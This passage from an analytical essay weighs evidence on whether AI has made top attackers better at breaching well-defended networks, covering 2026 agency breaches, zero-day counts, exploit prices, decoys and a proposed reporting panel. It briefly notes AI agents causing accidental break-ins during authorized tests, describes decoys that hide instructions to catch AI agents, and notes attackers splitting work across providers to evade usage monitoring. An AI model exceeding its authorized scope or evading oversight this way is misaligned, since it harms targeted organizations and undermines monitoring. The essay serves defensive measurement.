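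If ODNI is also a member and researchers count it as a separate victim of the same breach, the total reaches ten and sets off the alarm. If the two other spy agencies are members and hackers really got into them, the total is twelve. How researchers count one day's attacks would determine whether they announce a rise in the elite breach rate.

Counting only well-defended systems would lower the total. It would exclude the FBI's jobs website and the open-source analysis system, leaving at most two of the four extra breaches and a total of at most seven. The usual five would need the same filtering, so the total might be lower still.

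### A harbinger, or familiar espionage?

People who see these breaches as an early sign have a good argument about scale. In about a week, the hackers seem to have reached several agencies with a free program and, probably, AI models that cost little to run. Many other groups can get the same program. Even if the first hackers to use it against US agencies were experienced spies, less capable attackers could follow, and agencies would have to fix neglected systems much faster than they are used to.

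The argument holds even if attackers get no better at beating strong defenses. In November 2025, after Anthropic described the first large AI-run spying campaign, an expert named Shanahan told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI agents would not necessarily make well-secured government networks easier to enter. Shanahan expected AI to let one person do the work of a dozen or more, and organizations with weak security to suffer as a result. The known facts of the 2026 breaches fit that forecast well.

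Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American developer of offensive hacking tools, thinks that attackers who use Artex gain speed but lose stealth and depth. Spies need both to stay inside a classified network for years. Lin's company might benefit if people think free tools are limited, but the FBI also describes Artex as noisy.

The hackers may have better methods that they chose not to use. Another expert, Wallin, told Breaking Defense that using publicly available tools lets a skilled group save its own tools for later. If the hackers did hold back, the Artex breaches reveal little about the most that Chinese intelligence can do, with or without AI.

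The known facts should change a forecaster's mind about peak capability only slightly. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 50 percent probability that AI has made the best attackers better at beating strong defenses. If it has, the chance of at least one AI-assisted breach of an unclassified agency system in a year like 2026 might be 90 percent. If AI has only made attacks cheaper, the chance might still be 80 percent. Seeing such a breach would then raise the forecaster's probability from 50 to 53 percent.

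Now suppose officials confirmed that AI had helped hackers get into a classified system, and that the chance of this was 5 percent if peak capability had risen and 1 percent if it hadn't. The probability that peak capability had risen would then increase to 83 percent. These figures are invented, but the two cases would still differ under many other plausible values.

The absence of a known breach of a classified network is also only weak evidence that AI has not helped the best attackers. Agencies usually keep these networks separate from the internet, so a tool that attacks internet-facing systems can't reach them directly. And if someone did get in, the government might not tell the public.

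More information about the three breaches could help decide between the two views.

| Question | Answer that would suggest a gain in peak capability | Answer that would suggest familiar espionage with a faster tool |
|---|---|---|
| How did the hackers get in? | They got past working defenses or used a flaw with no fix | They used a flaw the agency should have fixed, or a stolen password |
| How far did they get? | They moved from the first system into closely guarded ones | They stayed in exposed or widely shared systems |
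| What did Artex do? | It found a way in that skilled people had missed | It tried known exploits, and people did the harder work |
| Which model did it use? | One of the most capable, with a weaker model failing at the same task | A cheap model that has been available for months |
| Had the same hackers tried before? | Yes, and they had failed against similar defenses | They had already succeeded, or had never tried |

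The answer about earlier attempts would be the most informative, because it comes closest to comparing the same attackers with and without AI. It is also the least likely to become public, since an agency would have to reveal which attacks it had noticed and stopped. The Cyber Safety Review Board answered many such questions about the 2023 theft of officials' email, but not until the following year. An equally thorough account of the Artex breaches would probably take months, and attackers may have better tools by then.

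## Other evidence from real networks: zero-days, decoys and live tests

Even a full account of the Artex breaches would cover only three intrusions. The table compares six other measures from real networks that are available sooner than the results of such investigations or include more cases.

| Measure | Speed | Realism | Number of cases | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days found in use | Weeks to years after first use | Real attacks | About 8 to 22 a month | Better detection |
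| Newly disclosed flaws | Often months after discovery | No attack needed | About 5,000 to 11,000 a month | More money spent on searching |
| Time from disclosure to exploitation | Days to years | Real attacks, often on slow updaters | Hundreds a year | Unreliable dates |
| Exploit prices | As soon as a broker publishes a list | Indirect | A handful of lists | Advertising, and changes in how long exploits last |
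| Decoy systems | Minutes | Real attackers, fake targets | Up to millions of attempts | Skilled attackers stay away |
| Authorized attacks | Weeks to months | Real targets, hired attackers | Few, and mostly secret | Testers' skill and the limits on what they may do |

### Twenty-two zero-days in one month

Otto reported that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives 11 as the average for January to August, so that figure may already include August. If it does, the other seven months averaged about nine, and the increase in August was even larger.

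If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, 22 or more would turn up in only 0.2 percent of months. But attackers often need several flaws to get into one well-protected product, so zero-days tend to arrive in groups. If they came in threes, August would have about seven groups, compared with an average of just under four. At least that many would occur by chance in about 8 percent of months.

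Several things besides attackers' skill could raise the count. Defenders may have gotten better at noticing attacks. A software maker that uses AI to find and fix a flaw may check its records and learn that someone was already exploiting it. And attackers may be using up exploits they had saved. A spy agency normally uses a secret exploit sparingly, but if AI is likely to reveal the flaw within months, the agency might as well use it now. The count would then rise without anyone building better exploits, and fall again when the saved exploits ran out.

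The increase in exploited zero-days also started before the strongest models appeared. *Time to next exploit* (Robinson, 2025) found that they appeared 46 percent faster between January and May 2025 than in 2024. Totals also depend heavily on the source. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) compares two sources that list 320 and 89 zero-days for the same year.

Google's researchers attribute the growth in exploited flaws mainly to faster use of serious flaws that are already public, rather than to "a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, *Google*). According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, attackers exploited 141 flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. If those totals include the zero-days, attackers went from exploiting about 2.6 known flaws a month to 6.6, while monthly zero-days rose by only 38 percent. Faster use of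 known flaws mostly threatens organizations that are slow to install fixes, so it is weak evidence about the best-defended organizations.

A case from May 2026 is more informative. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented that. Researchers could measure peak capability more closely by counting only AI-assisted zero-days in well-defended products such as phones and browsers, but they would find very few.

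### More flaws, and more money to find them

Epoch AI counted newly disclosed flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organizations. After Anthropic gave some companies access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline that month and 262 percent above it in May.

The access came with up to $100 million of free use, so companies were also searching much harder. The May count was 3.6 times the baseline. If spending had also risen 3.6-fold and the number of flaws found per dollar had stayed the same, the extra spending would explain the increase without a better model.

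The code library curl is a useful exception because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI suggests that earlier tools had found everything Mythos Preview would have found. But curl may simply have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

Newly disclosed flaws also reflect defenders' work more directly than attackers' success. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against organizations that update promptly. After a surge in disclosures, breaches could therefore fall among the best-defended organizations and rise among the rest.

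Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI. That is 1.3 percent, about the same as for flaws in general. Google's figure for all flaws disclosed in 2026 is lower, at 0.23 percent, partly because VulnCheck also counts older flaws that attackers have only just started using.

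Researchers could separate the effect of better models from that of bigger budgets by giving each new model the same budget to search for flaws in a fixed set of old versions of well-protected programs. They would have to make sure the model had not learned about the flaws in training, since many would have become public in the meantime.

### From disclosure to attack

If AI helps attackers turn a published fix into a working exploit, the time between disclosure and attack should shrink. The most dramatic figures come from a website called the Zero Day Clock, where the median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021, six days in 2023 and four hours in 2024, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Most of that drop happened before AI models were much good at building exploits, so AI can't be the main cause.

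Jericho, who works on a rival database, thinks the drop mostly reflects poor data. The clock's website defines its measure in two ways, one ending when attackers use an exploit and the other when an exploit becomes available. Few organizations tracked exploitation in 2018, so many early attacks probably went unrecorded. Jericho concedes this is nearly impossible to prove without the clock's raw data.

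Including recent flaws also makes delays look too short, just as including recent intrusions makes dwell times look too short. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution whose true median is always 120 days. Among flaws disclosed during the past six months, the attacks seen so far would have a median delay of only about 42 days. A chart of median delay by disclosure date would therefore seem to show attackers getting faster every year.

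Garrity's figures for the first half of 2026 are mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. The number of published flaws had grown by 45 percent in half a year, which alone could lower the median because attackers had more new flaws to choose from. The figures predate the wave of attacks in the autumn.

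Kutscher reports an average for 2025 of minus seven days, meaning that exploitation came, on average, a week before the fix. This average can be misleading because one zero-day exploited long before its fix can outweigh many slower attacks. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth flaw 115 days before it, the average is minus seven days, even though nine of the ten flaws were fixed before they were exploited.

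Security researchers' publishing habits also affect when exploitation begins. In an older study, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier when someone released exploit code before a fix was available.

Individual cases with good dates avoid some of these problems. In February 2026, a serious flaw that an AI research agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software became public. Markovic reports that Google saw one group exploit it within four days and five more within seven. The elite defenders in the earlier example install fixes within two days, so an attack that took four days would come too late to exploit the flaw.

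### What brokers pay for exploits

If AI made it easier to break into hardened products, the price of exploits for them should fall. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, and some publish what they will pay. One broker, Crowdfense, offered up to $3 million for a phone exploit in 2019 and $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024. Prices probably rose because phone makers improved their defenses faster than exploit builders improved their methods, although stronger demand would also raise prices.

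These offers predate models like Mythos, so they are only a baseline. Published prices are also partly advertising, and what buyers actually pay usually stays secret.

Even accurate exploit prices could be misleading, because AI may shorten the time before a software maker finds and fixes the flaw an exploit uses. Suppose an exploit costs $5 million and works for a year. If the price falls to $2 million but each exploit lasts only three months, a year's access takes four exploits and costs $8 million. Researchers should therefore track the cost of a year's access to the same product.

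### Decoys that record AI agents

A decoy system is a machine that someone puts online for attackers to find. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so almost any activity on it is suspicious, and its owner can watch an attack as it happens.

VulnCheck runs decoys with real, vulnerable software. In the first half of 2026, the decoys recorded attacks using only 61 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws. They recorded attacks on a larger share of the flaws in AI products, 10 of 28. In attacks on one of those products, the intruders collected passwords and keys, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

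A decoy can also test whether its visitor is an AI agent. The research group Palisade hid instructions in the text its decoys displayed. An ordinary attack program would ignore them, and a person would need several seconds to read and answer, but an AI agent might obey almost immediately. In a trial of about three months that began in late 2024, Palisade recorded more than eight million hacking attempts but only eight possible AI agents. Tools like Artex did not exist then, so a repeat would probably find many more, though attackers can train or instruct their agents to ignore such traps.

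Besides counting agents, decoys could measure how attackers' success rate changes with difficulty, which the earlier model had to assume. Researchers could build many similar fake companies, give them different levels of protection, and record how many attackers get past each level. If a well-protected set of decoys received a thousand serious attempts a month and 1 percent succeeded, researchers would have an 84 percent chance of detecting a rise to 2 percent within one month. With fifty elite defenders and five breaches a year, reaching the same chance of detection took two years.

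The best attackers are unlikely to use a valuable exploit on a company they have never heard of. Decoys inside elite defenders' networks would be more attractive targets. These decoys would record only intruders who had already got in, but those are the ones researchers most want to know about.

### Authorized attacks on live networks

Elite defenders also hire people to attack their systems. Since 2014 the Bank of England has run a program called CBEST, in which testers attack financial firms' live systems the way real attackers would. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU program followed in 2018, and since January 2025 EU law has required financial firms selected by regulators to undergo such a test at least every three years. Most of the firm's security staff do not know about the test in advance, so it shows whether they notice an attack, which AISI's ranges could not do.

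Regulators generally publish common weaknesses but not how often the testers succeed. Even a success rate covering every test would be hard to interpret, because testers differ in skill and must avoid damaging the systems. A better design would randomly assign some firms to testers who use AI agents and others to equally skilled testers who don't. If AI raised the success rate from 30 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 42 tests of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Fifty firms, each tested once every three years, would take about five years to provide all 84 tests.

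AI agents could make such tests much more frequent. Palo Alto Networks told Epoch AI's readers in a published account that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of authorized hacking in under three weeks. This shows how much more testing is possible, though not whether the models got further than people would have.

The agents are cheap to run, but they would need close and expensive supervision on a live payment system, given the accidental break-ins of summer 2026.

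### Six sources of warning that could get worse

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reviews six sources of information about AI hacking: tests of models, defenders' own use of AI to find weaknesses, hacking tools that anyone can download, criminals' forums and markets, investigations after attacks, and AI companies' usage logs. It argues that information about the most skilled attackers is especially likely to disappear.

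Defenders' results are often a good guide to what attackers could do. An AI tester from the company XBOW ranked first on a platform that pays for reports of security flaws. But companies choose which results to publish. Free hacking tools show at least some of what attackers have, although the maker of one, HexStrike-AI, withheld parts of it to avoid helping attackers.

Criminals' conversations can reveal what they want and will pay for. A study of their discussions from January to July 2025 found that they generally doubted AI was useful for attacks. Those findings are now out of date, and skilled attackers rarely discuss their methods in such conversations.

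Usage logs will become less informative if attackers leave the big AI companies' services because open models have become good enough or safeguards too strict. Attackers can also divide an attack among several companies' models so that no company sees the whole operation. According to the review, the prospects are better for keeping a rough idea of what models can do, provided that testers add active defenses and measure stealth.

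It recommends that governments create an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange" to combine signals from AI developers, cloud companies and others. The exchange would help investigators connect attacks, but it could not produce a breach rate without a count of the organizations at risk and responses from those with nothing to report.

### A panel modelled on disease surveillance

Health agencies track influenza without counting every case. In many countries, selected clinics report each week how many patients they saw and how many had flu-like symptoms. They report even when they have no cases, so an agency can tell a quiet week from a missing report. Some clinics also send samples to a laboratory.

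A similar panel could include fifty elite defenders, chosen by the security measures already in place, and 200 ordinary organizations. Each month, members would report three numbers confidentially:

- attempts: deliberate efforts to get into the organization that led its staff to investigate, excluding routine automated scanning
- near misses: attacks that got past at least one layer of defense before someone stopped them
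- breaches

The panel would detect a change much sooner by counting near misses than by counting breaches. If the elite members had five breaches a year and ten near misses for each breach, they would average 12.5 near misses a quarter. With an alarm threshold of 22 near misses a quarter, researchers would detect a doubling of the rate in its first quarter 75 percent of the time, with false alarms in fewer than 4 percent of years. Annual counts of breaches caught a doubling only 54 percent of the time.

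Near misses would also double if attackers tried twice as often, so researchers would need to compare them with the number of attempts. A rise in the share of attempts that get past the first layer would be better evidence of skill.

Better monitoring could also increase the number of reported near misses without any rise in the true number. The organizers could check for this by running harmless, unannounced test intrusions on members. If elite members noticed 60 of 100 tests one year and 80 of 100 the next, an increase from 30 to 40 reported near misses would suggest that the true number had stayed at 50. A central laboratory, like the ones that examine flu samples, could look for signs of AI and judge whether attackers had beaten working defenses.

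A regulator could force organizations to join, but they would be reluctant to report mistakes it might punish. US aviation has a better system, in which pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems confidentially to NASA. NASA can't punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. An independent institute could collect the panel's reports in the same way, with a law protecting the reports from lawsuits. Intelligence agencies would probably report only to a government body such as Britain's NCSC, which could pass on totals without naming the agencies.

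For an elite member, taking part might require a quarter of an analyst's time, or about $50,000 a year. An ordinary member might need one day a month, or about $12,000 a year. Membership would then cost the 250 organizations about $4.9 million a year, and a central staff of twenty might cost another $5 million. These are rough guesses. A member's lawyers may worry more about a leak than about the staff time, because a record of which defenses nearly failed would be very valuable to spies. Members should therefore keep the details on their own systems and send only counts and carefully selected samples.

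Another difficulty is that many ordinary members would not notice an intruder without better monitoring. If the organizers provided that monitoring, they would have to warn members about attacks, and those members would gradually become better defended than the organizations they represent. Replacing a fifth of the members each year would limit the problem.

A panel that started in 2027 would also have no baseline from before capable AI agents existed. Elite members might be able to reconstruct earlier near misses from their investigation files, but ordinary members that had already deleted their logs could not.
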